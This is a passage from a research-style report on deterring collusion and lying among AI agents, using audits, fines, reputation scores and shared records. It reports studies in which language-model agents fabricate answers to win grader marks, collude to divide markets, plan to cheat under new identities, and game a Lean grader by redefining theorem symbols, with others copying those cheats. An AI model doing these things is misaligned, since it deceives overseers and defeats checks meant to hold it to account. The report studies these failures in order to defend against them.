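*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off in the training of small language models. The models were trained on marks from an automatic grader that could not check facts, and they learned to win marks by making things up. In one set-up, the models invented details 97% of the time when asked about things that don't exist, such as made-up studies, laws and towns. The researchers then audited a random share of the answers with better graders. An audited answer received the better graders' mark, minus a fine if the original mark had been much too generous.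 The researchers varied the share of answers audited and the size of the fine but kept their product the same.

| Answers audited | Relative fine | How often judges preferred the trained model to the untrained one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

The "untrained" model had been through basic training but not the graded stage. Frequent light fines improved the quality of the answers noticeably more than rare heavy ones, which had almost no effect.

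Part of the reason is specific to training. A rare, enormous penalty makes a few answers dominate an update to the model, which makes learning erratic. The result therefore applies more to agents that learn from penalties than to agents that read about a penalty and weigh it. The models were also tiny by current standards, with one to two billion parameters, and they weren't colluding.

Agents that weigh the consequences of lying may need those consequences spelled out. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose between honest and misleading reports under different audit policies. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each report, they nearly always chose the one with the highest payoff, which was the honest report under one policy and concealment under another. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the policy, they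 chose honesty much less often. A warehouse owner who wants a penalty to deter lying should probably state in the agents' instructions how likely the penalty is and how large, because a log could have much less effect if agents have to infer its consequences.

Heavy penalties also hurt honest agents. If each checker wrongly disputes 1% of true claims, as before, an agent that files 20 true reports, with two checkers each, has a 33% chance of facing at least one dispute. If the owner fines disputed claims without investigating them, an honest agent's risk of being fined also grows with each report it files. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a harsher penalty as doing disproportionately more harm to the wrongly accused. In that model, an overseer who doesn't bear the harm will choose severe penalties and little checking, while one who takes it into account will check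 more and punish less.

### How long do people keep a shared secret?

Checks by outsiders are one source of exposure, and members of the coalition are another. Grimes tried to put a number on the second. In his model, each conspirator has the same small chance *p* of giving the secret away in any year, deliberately or by accident, and one leak is enough. If *N* people know the secret, the chance that it is out after *t* years is

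1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

This is close to the warehouse formula, with years in place of claims. A later paper using the model, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, describes the process as memoryless, meaning a group that has kept its secret for ten years is as likely to be exposed in the eleventh year as it was in the first.

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals: Tuskegee, the FBI laboratory, and PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. PRISM gave the lowest estimate, about 4 in a million per person per year, which assumes that 30,000 people kept the secret for six years. At that rate, a moon-landing hoax involving NASA's peak workforce of 411,000 would have had a 95% chance of being exposed within 3.7 years. With 1,000 conspirators, the chance of exposure within ten years would be 4%.

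For four conspirators it is about 0.02%, or about 1% with the highest of the three estimates, which is 60 times the lowest. Ross notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this type can't rule out a small conspiracy that needs no new members, and the warehouse coalition is one.

The model has drawn criticism. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that it rests on three cases and on guesses about how many people were involved. All three conspiracies came to light, so the sample leaves out every secret that was kept. Grimes concedes that this could bias *p* upwards, but thinks that his cautious assumptions more than offset it. For example, he counted the whole staff of an organisation as conspirators, which lowers *p*.

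However, Grimes counts people the same way when he applies the model, and there it makes exposure look more likely. Hagen suggests that a few hundred people might have been able to reveal a faked moon landing. With 300 conspirators instead of 411,000, and the same *p*, the chance of exposure after ten years is about 1%.

Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst worked for the organisations concerned, found out what they were doing and objected. That makes the cases poor evidence about how often conspirators talk. The three whistleblowers look more like the six outsiders in the warehouse, who have access to the building but no share in the profits.

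Robbins also found a mathematical error. For groups whose members die or leave, the original curves showed the chance of past exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes published a *Correction* (2016) in which the curves only rise, and kept the main conclusions, which assumed groups of constant size. The corrected curves are the relevant ones for short-lived agents. With 5,000 conspirators, a *p* of 5 in a million and a membership that halves every ten years, the chance of exposure levels off at about 30%. Agents deleted after the job can no longer confess, so the risk from confession stops growing, but the risk from their recorded claims can keep growing for as long as the record lasts.

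Nobody has measured *p* for language-model agents. It could be far higher than for people, since many agents write their plans down.

### Fining firms that divide a market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested repeated monitoring and penalties on language models. They reused Lin and colleagues' market of two firms and two products and told the agents to maximise long-run profit. The agents cannot communicate. Collusion here means dividing the market, with each firm specialising in one product.

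The experiment compared three regimes:

- **Ungoverned:** the agents received no rules about competition.
- **Written prohibition:** every prompt contained a notice that banned coordinating output, dividing the market and holding back production. It warned that somebody might be monitoring the agents, but no penalties followed.
- **Monitoring and penalties:** a program checked the firms' output every round for four warning signs: simultaneous changes, unusually rigid output, high market concentration and specialisation. A firm that set it off first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round (with a minimum of $200), and finally a suspension. Firms could earn relief by behaving competitively. Every round, both firms read a public notice of their standing, and an append-only log recorded each sanction with its grounds.

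GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played against copies of themselves and against each other. The researchers ran each of the six pairings 15 times per regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. They scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how unevenly a firm split its output between the products and how concentrated the market was, each compared with its value at the Nash equilibrium. Market concentration is the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 when two firms share a product equally and 1 when one firm has it all.

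| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Monitoring and penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scoring 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The score was lower under monitoring and penalties than under either alternative in all six pairings. That is a large and consistent effect.

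The written prohibition had little effect on average, but its effect differed between models. It lowered the mean score for pairs of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 and raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Written rules can work in other settings. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), a planning agent had a confidential file and could send it to a better specialist at another organisation, which was forbidden without approval. The agent broke this restriction in 46 of 384 runs with no rule in the prompt, in 27 with a brief rule, and in none with a detailed one. But that rule described a single recognisable act, and asking for approval was almost as rewarding as breaking the rule. The market prohibition instead covered a pattern that emerges over many rounds, and the rest of the prompt instructed agents to maximise profit.

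#### Did the threat deter them?

In 81 of the 90 runs with monitoring, the system imposed at least one sanction. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total, and the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. The agents probably adjusted after a warning or a fine rather than in response to the threat alone, since an effective threat would have left few violations to punish. The notices likely helped by advising them to "diversify across commodities".

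Detection was also far easier than in the warehouse. The program had access to both firms' true output in every round, so a firm that kept specialising was almost certain to trigger it eventually. Fines of no more than one round's profit can work under those conditions. At a *d* of 0.066 they would be far too small, because the penalty has to be about 15 times the gain.

The two components of the collusion score, concentration and specialisation, were also two of the four warning signs that the system punished. An agent that followed the advice to diversify would improve its score whether or not buyers got a better deal. Agents might also learn to stay just inside the fixed thresholds.

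Profits could be a more independent measure, and they fell by 16% compared with the ungoverned runs. The paper doesn't state whether the reported profits are net of fines, but they probably are, because it says that fines come out of a firm's payoff and attributes the lower profits to both weaker collusion and the sanctions. Still, fines are unlikely to explain the whole drop of about $13,000 per run. There were 427 fines over 90 runs, so the average fine would have to be about $2,700 to account for it. The paper reproduces the notice sent to one firm that was paying the top rate of 100%, and that firm's latest fine was $1,442.

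Lower profits don't necessarily mean lower prices either. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than the other firm could, so pushing both firms to make both products raises their costs. The prices buyers paid, or the total benefit to buyers, would be better evidence than profits.

#### What about the record?

The experiment provides very little evidence about the effect of records alone. The monitored firms faced a detector, fines, public notices and advice together, and no group of runs had a log without penalties. The effect might be just as large with the fines but without the log, since the detector worked from the market's own history.

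The detector also used quantities and market shares, which the simulation always reported correctly, rather than claims made by the agents. A firm could not report making 50 units when it had made 80. The warehouse owner has no such data and depends on what the agents report.

To test whether a shared record deters coordinated lying, researchers would have to let agents report their own output and give some of them a reason to misreport it together. They could then compare runs with neither a record nor penalties, with only a record, with only penalties, and with both. The runs would also have to be long enough to show whether coalitions lie less as the record grows or lie more after getting away with it for a while.

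## Can reputation systems penalise groups that lie?

A fine only hurts a contractor that still exists and can pay. Reputation systems instead score agents on their recorded past, and owners give fewer or less valuable jobs to agents with low scores. This could work well against a lone liar, but much of the record consists of what agents report about each other, so members of a coalition can influence one another's scores.

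### From entries to a score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple scoring rule:

score = (confirmed + 1) / (confirmed + refuted + 2)

If checkers have confirmed eight of an agent's claims and refuted two, its score is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. The added 1 and 2 have the same effect as starting every agent with one confirmed and one refuted claim. A new agent therefore scores 0.5, and one confirmed claim raises its score to 0.67 instead of 1.

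Now suppose the agent belongs to the warehouse coalition, and its three partners add 20 favourable entries. Its score rises to 29/32, or about 0.91. The owner would have to refute seven more claims to bring it back to about 0.74. If each lie has a 6.6% chance of exposure, as it did with two random checkers and a coalition of four, the agent would tell about 106 lies on average before seven were exposed.

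The coalition may not need the extra praise to score well. If the owner counts every claim that nobody exposes as confirmed, an agent that always lies will score about 0.93, because checkers catch only 6.6% of its lies. An honest agent whose two checkers each wrongly dispute 1% of true claims will score about 0.98, if disputes count as refutations. The score measures how often an agent gets caught, so a poor detector gives every agent a high score. It would be better to count a claim as confirmed only when independent evidence, such as a weighbridge reading, supports it.

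The owner can also limit how much one group contributes. If the owner counts at most two favourable entries per contractor and all three partners belong to one contractor, the 20 entries raise the score only from 0.75 to 0.79. If each partner belongs to a different contractor, the score reaches 0.83.

Once the owner exposes one member of a coalition, it can delete every rating that member gave, which also lowers the scores of the agent's partners. Marking down everyone who ever agreed with the liar would be risky, because most of a liar's reports may be about real deliveries, and honest agents will have agreed with those.

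### Weighting raters by their own standing

Another defence is to give more weight to ratings from agents that others trust. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) did this in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, which they designed for file-sharing networks where some computers handed out fake files. Applied to the warehouse, it works like this:

1. Each agent divides its trust among the others in proportion to its good experiences with them. Bad experiences can reduce an agent's share to zero but not below it.
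2. All ten agents start with equal standing. Each passes its standing to the others in the proportions it chose.
3. The calculation repeats until the numbers stop changing.

Praise from a distrusted agent counts for little if it is weighted by that agent's own standing. But suppose four colluding agents trust only each other, while outsiders place 10% of their trust in the coalition. In each round, the coalition keeps all its standing and gains a tenth of everyone else's. It starts with 40% of the total, has about 93% after 20 rounds, and approaches 100% over time.

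EigenTrust therefore returns a fixed share of all standing, *a*, to a few agents that the designers trust in advance. If those are all outsiders, the coalition's final share *T* satisfies

*T* = (1 − *a*)(*T* + 0.1(1 − *T*)).

The table compares this with a coalition that divides its trust equally among all the other agents.

| Share returned each round | Coalition trusts only itself | Coalition trusts everyone equally |
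| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 13% |
| 10% | 47% | 11% |
| 30% | 19% | 8% |

Returning 30% removes most of the benefit of hoarding trust. It also makes the scores depend more heavily on the opinions of the agents that the designers picked, so a coalition that gets one of its members into that group can do a lot of damage. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust greatly reduced the number of fake files, even when the malicious computers cooperated. But a user could open those files and recognise them as fake. Outsiders who rarely notice a phantom delivery might give the coalition much more than 10% of their trust.

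### Starting again under a new name

Suppose checkers have confirmed two of an agent's claims and refuted eight. Its score under the beta rule is 0.25, and its contractor can double that to 0.5 by registering the same agent under a new name. To prevent this, the owner has to treat newcomers at least as badly as known liars, which is hard on honest newcomers.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that distrust of newcomers is largely unavoidable when people can change names freely. In their model, people repeatedly meet new partners and occasionally make mistakes. They can cooperate if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have a record, and no other stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation. An entry fee would let everyone trust newcomers, but it would keep out honest people who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick also describe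 a system in which an intermediary gives each person a single free name that can't be replaced.

A field experiment on eBay gives some idea of what a seller loses by starting again under a new name. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, had an established dealer sell matched lots of old postcards, some under the dealer's usual name and some under new ones. Buyers paid 8.1% more under the established name. If warehouse owners paid a similar premium, a contractor with small orders would lose little by abandoning a bad name, especially compared with the $1,000 from one phantom delivery.

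A contractor can also register many identities and have them praise each other, which is called a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources. The earlier calculations of limits on coalition size assumed that the owner could tell how many separate contractors there were. If one contractor can register 40 agents, those calculations overstate the owner's protection.

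*Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no useful scoring rule can resist fake identities if it uses only the pattern of ratings and gives no participant special status. Roughly, an attacker can build a copy of the whole network from its own identities, and the rule will score the copy the same as the original. Rules that measure trust from a chosen starting point can do better. Suppose the starting point is the owner, who directly trusts only the weighbridge agent, and the weighbridge agent gives the coalition two units of trust. If agents can't pass on more trust than they receive, no more than two units can reach the coalition, even if it adds a thousand identities that praise each other.

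That prevents a coalition from inventing supporters. But it doesn't help the owner if the weighbridge agent gives the four agents a lot of trust because it has never noticed their lies.

### Should the score belong to the instance, the model or the operator?

With AI agents, it is unclear who should carry the score. A score for each running copy of an agent (an instance) would rarely be based on enough claims to be useful, and a contractor could escape it by deleting the copy.

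A score for the model uses far more evidence than a score for one contractor. If 200 contractors run the same model and each has one refuted claim out of five, any one of them may have been unlucky, but 200 refuted claims out of 1,000 point to a problem with the model or its usual instructions. But the model's score would be unfair as a punishment, because an honest contractor would lose business when another contractor told the same model to lie. It would also weaken deterrence, since a dishonest contractor would keep all the profit from a lie and bear only a small part of the damage to the score.

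The operator, here the contractor, is the best target for penalties because it collects the money, chooses the model and can decide to stop lying. It also usually outlasts its agents, though it may set up a new company. *Distributional AGI Safety*, the DeepMind proposal, ties each agent to its owner's legal identity for a similar reason.

It therefore makes sense to use operator scores to set penalties and separate model records to predict errors. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity link its operator, model or software version, wallet authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. When an operator retrains or replaces the model, the owner could keep past lies in the operator's score but give the old record less weight when predicting the new model's accuracy. Otherwise a contractor could build a good record with a careful model and then swap in a cheaper one.

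Showing everyone which model an agent uses may have side effects. In *Diagon* (2026), a simulated market where AI agents trade work, agents that could see each other's model families traded much less with agents from other families. This did not improve the quality of the work or the agents' wealth overall. Auditors may need to know which model an agent uses more than its trading partners do.

### What changed ratings in human markets

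People who rate each other often give suspiciously positive ratings. *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) found that only 0.6% of buyers' ratings in early eBay data were negative. Some buyers did not complain because sellers could retaliate with a bad rating. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) found that buyers became more satisfied afterwards. Sellers did not leave the site at a higher rate, so the improvement probably came from existing sellers behaving better.

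Airbnb tested a different remedy, hiding guests' and hosts' reviews until both had submitted one. This resembles making warehouse agents commit to an answer before anyone reveals theirs. In *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*, Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) found that hiding reviews led to more reviews, less retaliation and lower ratings. But the more honest ratings did not measurably help the platform weed out bad hosts or guests. Neither method stops partners who agree beforehand on what to say.

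Purchased reviews are closer to the warehouse problem. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed products whose sellers recruited Amazon reviewers through private Facebook groups. Ratings rose briefly, and the purchased reviews increased sales substantially. When the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, which suggests that many of the products were poor. Amazon deleted many of the purchased reviews, but only after more than 100 days on average, by which time sellers had already benefited.

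Making reviewers prove that they were customers helps. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared the same hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and Expedia, where only paying guests could. Independent hotels with small owners have more to gain from faking reviews than chain hotels with large owners, and they had an estimated seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor, out of an average of 120 reviews. The estimate comes from differences between the two sites, because the researchers couldn't identify individual fakes. A warehouse owner could similarly accept ratings only from agents that worked on the delivery. The coalition would then have to arrange transactions among its own members, which takes resources but may still be worthwhile.

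### Do language-model agents respond to reputation?

*House Rules*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives the clearest evidence that reviews affect how much agents trade. Its agents bought and sold code, played in a poker tournament and talked in a public chat. Removing public reviews while keeping the same cooperative instructions reduced purchases over three hours from 12.2 to 2.5. However, more sales do not necessarily mean more honest sellers. When agents could see each other's model families, one invited others running the same model to coordinate, but none answered. The experiment assigned no coalition, so it can't show whether reviews would still have worked if agents had formed one.

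Other arrangements can encourage cooperation better than reputation does. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where everyone does better by cooperating but each player is tempted not to. The models consistently chose not to cooperate in games played only once. The researchers then tried repeating the game with the same partner, giving players a reputation by showing their past behaviour to new partners, letting a mediator choose for the players, and letting players agree on payments that depended on what each did. Mediation and payment contracts worked best. The games did not include groups lying to outsiders.

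Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, did include colluding agents. In their main game, a donor can give up *c* so that a recipient gains *b*, which is larger than *c*. Partners change every round, and the recipient posts public gossip about the donor. A donor who refuses saves *c* now, but may lose *b* in the next round when it needs help from somebody who has read the gossip. If γ is how much an agent values a payoff one round later compared with now, giving can pay when

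γ × *b* ≥ *c*.

If *c* is 1 and *b* is 5, for example, γ only needs to be 0.2. Cooperation fails if everyone knows when the game will end, because a donor in the last round can no longer benefit from a good reputation, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. A contractor in the last week of its contract is in a similar position. Cooperation can also collapse if everyone lies in the gossip.

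Gossip consistently increased cooperation across the eight models tested. Zhu and colleagues report that it still worked when gossipers colluded, partly because agents compared gossip with their own experience. That is encouraging for warehouse agents that can check some claims themselves. But a recipient in the donation game always knows whether it received help, while an agent outside the loading bay may have no experience to compare with a false report.

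In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested a coalition of identities controlled by one operator. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. The operator controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase. Whenever an identity's score dropped below 0.3, the operator replaced that identity with a new one that started at 0.8.

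Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputation scores, while the fraudulent identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. The operator behind the fraudulent identities still earned 10–17% of sellers' revenue when it controlled nine sellers, compared with less than 5% when it controlled three. Bids also fell from about ten per round with three fraudulent sellers to six with nine, so honest sellers may have suffered too. Instructing buyers to be sceptical reduced the operator's revenue share by about 30% when it controlled six sellers.

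The starting score of 0.8 let the operator benefit easily from new names. But the fraudulent identities did not rate each other, so the experiment did not test the false praise that a warehouse coalition could supply. Although Karten and colleagues also ran the market with reputations hidden, they report the main results only with reputations visible, so it is unclear how much the scores helped.

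#### When buyers can put a price on a lie

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated sellers that ran on GPT-4o. All of them said they intended to cheat near the end of the game when only reputation restrained them, and about 63% intended to leave and return under a new identity. The researchers asked the sellers about these plans before they acted, and the questions may have suggested some of the ideas.

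Sellers could then attach a warrant to a claim by putting up a deposit. A buyer who received worse goods than advertised could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. Selling a bad product as a good one earned $6 if nobody challenged it but lost $2 after a successful challenge. Honestly selling a good product earned $4. Lying under a warrant therefore earns less on average than honesty once the chance of a successful challenge exceeds 25%.

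Warrants reduced the average number of counterfeit transactions from 45.8 to 14.0 over five runs, and both buyers and sellers earned more. The penalty depended on the claim instead of the seller's history, so a liar could not escape it by taking a new name. However, buyers always learned a product's true quality after buying it. In further tests with financial pressure on sellers, warrants did little to reduce counterfeits during a price war. Sellers also had a communication channel in those tests, and there were far fewer counterfeits under reputation alone than before, at 7 to 10 per run. The paper does not establish why, so the size of the improvement may depend a lot on the set-up.

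Mistaken complaints from buyers are another difficulty. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, language models competing for sales invented product features in 63–80% of listings even when instructed to be honest. The platform could see complaints but not whether a listing was true. If it had lowered scores in proportion to complaints, honest sellers would have lost reputation too. The proposed rule therefore ignores complaints up to a threshold slightly above the normal rate of mistakes. It penalises the excess more heavily for trusted sellers, on the assumption that buyers scrutinise them less. With the settings used in the experiments, a seller with a perfect score loses 4.6 times as much per excess complaint as one with a score of zero.

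Models invented far fewer features when this penalty came with a reminder to reconsider their behaviour after losing reputation. The rule estimates the normal complaint rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints. This works only if nearly honest sellers are the largest group, so a large enough coalition could make its own complaint rate look normal.

### Agent registries in use

Several blockchains now host public registries for AI agents. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed separate registries for agents' identities, client feedback, and independent checks of agents' work. The identity and feedback registries opened on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later.

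Liu (2026) found in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* that the first 10,000 identities appeared within 7.7 hours and belonged to only 394 wallets, so they did not represent thousands of independent agents. By the later cut-off for the feedback data, clients had submitted 980 ratings of these agents, 65.8% of them from a single address.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 173,473 registrations across the three blockchains by May 13, 2026. They flagged reviewers as possible Sybils if their wallets' funds traced back to the same source.

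| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

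Two strangers may have bought cryptocurrency from the same exchange, so shared funding doesn't prove collusion. But the largest linked groups also rated many agents using the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. At least 98.7% of feedback on each blockchain contained neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

The scoring method makes manipulation even easier. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and ratings have almost no upper or lower limit. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Restricting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent that, but the median agent scoring below 90 would still need only one extra perfect rating to reach 90. Submitting that rating on Base cost about a quarter of a cent. The standard's designers warn against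 using unfiltered averages and expect other services to calculate better scores, but Xiong and colleagues found that the promised system for judging reviewers did not yet exist.

The only built-in restriction stops an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it, and an owner can get around this by creating another wallet. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each person or organisation rather than each address, using medians or trimmed averages, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. They also suggest that influencing a score should cost more when more money is at stake.

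The registries also leave the earlier identity problem unsolved. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer noted that an agent's registered identity does not appear to include the language model it uses. Identities are also transferable tokens, and feedback stays attached to the identifier, so a contractor could buy a trusted identity instead of earning one.

#### Making false praise cost money

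*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates scores from payments instead of written ratings. The payments are made through x402, a system that lets agents pay for online services automatically. The data cover 66 million payments between March and August 2026, worth $6.1 million in total.

Suppose the warehouse owner already pays a reliable label-scanning service. Another customer of that service pays a pallet-counting service that the owner has never used. Because they share a supplier, the owner has some reason to trust the other customer's choice, and the smallest payment along the route from the owner to the pallet counter limits how much trust can pass. A dishonest pallet counter can create fake customers and pay itself through them at almost no cost. But to influence the owner, those fake customers also have to pay the label-scanning service, and the attacker doesn't get that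 money back.

In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the best-performing version of these scores cost 20% of what the buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a method that only counted shared customers. That 20% may still be a small sum, since buyers in the full dataset had spent an average of about $37, which would make it roughly $7.50. The scores also predict which services agents will pay for next, so a service that lies convincingly may still score well if agents keep paying it.

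Ramji and colleagues' guarantee assumes that an attacker controls none of the providers a buyer already pays, but the warehouse owner already pays the contractors behind all four coalition members.

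## Do agents report the cheating they see, or copy it?

The outsiders in the warehouse see things that the owner doesn't, so the owner may learn of a phantom delivery only if one of them reports it. But an outsider that reads the record also learns what other agents get away with. It could report the coalition or start inventing deliveries of its own.

### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

In a Google DeepMind experiment, some agents reported cheating and some copied it, all within an hour and a half. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri et al., 2026) describes 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library, to which the system added every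 proof the grader accepted. They were told not to cheat, and that the system would detect cheating and give no credit for it.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the agents honestly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then an agent called prover-theta found that the grader let it redefine the symbols in a theorem. This is like proving that every even number is the sum of two primes after redefining "prime" to mean any whole number. The theorem's text stayed the same, so the grader accepted the proof and the library passed it on. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

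Nine of the 100 agents cheated without hesitation, and five more cheated after first refusing. Another 24 refused to cheat and audited the library, warned others, stopped work in protest or filed complaints. The remaining 62 never noticed the cheating. So nearly two thirds of the agents that knew about it objected without being asked.

Their objections changed nothing, for several reasons:

- The complaints went to a feedback address that nobody read until the run was over.
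- The agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the cheats. Paglieri and colleagues, whom Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes at length, consider this the main failure.
- Each problem closed permanently once an agent had submitted an accepted proof. An agent that stopped to investigate lost time, and one that boycotted the task left more problems to the cheats.

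The library also made the threat in the instructions less credible. One agent that gave in had seen others submit false proofs without consequence, and concluded that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Unpunished cheating can therefore embolden the agents that see it as well as those that do it.

The objecting agents found the false proofs in the same library, so hiding the library would also have removed their evidence. Similar behaviour appeared in independent runs, but agents may not object elsewhere. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents encouraged one another.

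The DeepMind run also can't show how much of the cheating the library caused. The agents that cheated were reading accepted cheats, losing problems to competitors and running out of easy problems, all at once. Those that searched the library may have been the most stuck. Separating these causes requires controlling what each agent sees.

### What an accepted cheat does

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules prohibited writing code specially to pass a test and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

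When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

Vaid then planted cheats in the record. Copies of the same model worked on the same problems, and Vaid chose how many accepted cheats each copy would see.

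| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

This is what controlled assignment adds to the DeepMind case. Agents that were more stuck or more inclined to cheat had no better chance of seeing a cheat, so the differences across each row must come from the record. (The 44% for Luna is so much higher than 7% because the team instructions explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated with that sentence and an empty record, against 4 of 68 without it.)

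Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected. In one experiment, Vaid added a line to an accepted cheat saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat's author had been penalised. Copying fell from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer decided which submissions to accept, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats cheated. The 34% is hard to interpret because between 7% and 44% of Luna agents, depending on their instructions, cheated without seeing any cheat.

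Vaid offers two compatible explanations for why agents copy cheats. One is that an accepted cheat signals permission, and agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. The other is that it supplies working code to an agent that has failed to pass the test honestly. A rejected cheat supplies the same code, so the advice to publicise every exposure carries a risk. A warehouse owner who announces that a contractor paid a $5,000 penalty for a phantom delivery reminds everyone that the checks are real. But if the announcement also explains how the contractor got the delivery past the weighbridge, some agents may try it. The owner can publish the penalty and keep the method in a part of the record that only auditors read.

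#### Warnings and networks

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. When the record gave the cheat no label, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% cheated after the same warning if it had been accepted. Unlike a warning in the chat, an honest agent's note above its own code in the record had almost no effect. DeepMind's objectors were in the worst position because they could only warn others after the grader had accepted the cheats.

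Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One agent was planted to always cheat and 64 to always be honest. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. This comparison is less reliable than those in the table because nobody assigned the cheating neighbours after the first round. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would make both agents and their neighbours more likely to cheat.

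Cheating didn't always carry over to a new problem. All 3,055 agents in the networks that moved on to a second problem followed the rule. In a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record.

#### When does a cheat take over?

Cheats spread more easily when honest success is rare. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derive a condition for this. Suppose each agent reads *k* earlier submissions that passed the tests. If exactly one is a cheat, the agent copies the method with probability θ. If none is, it solves the problem honestly with probability *u*. While cheats are still rare, each new generation multiplies their share of the passing submissions by about

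*k*θ/*u*.

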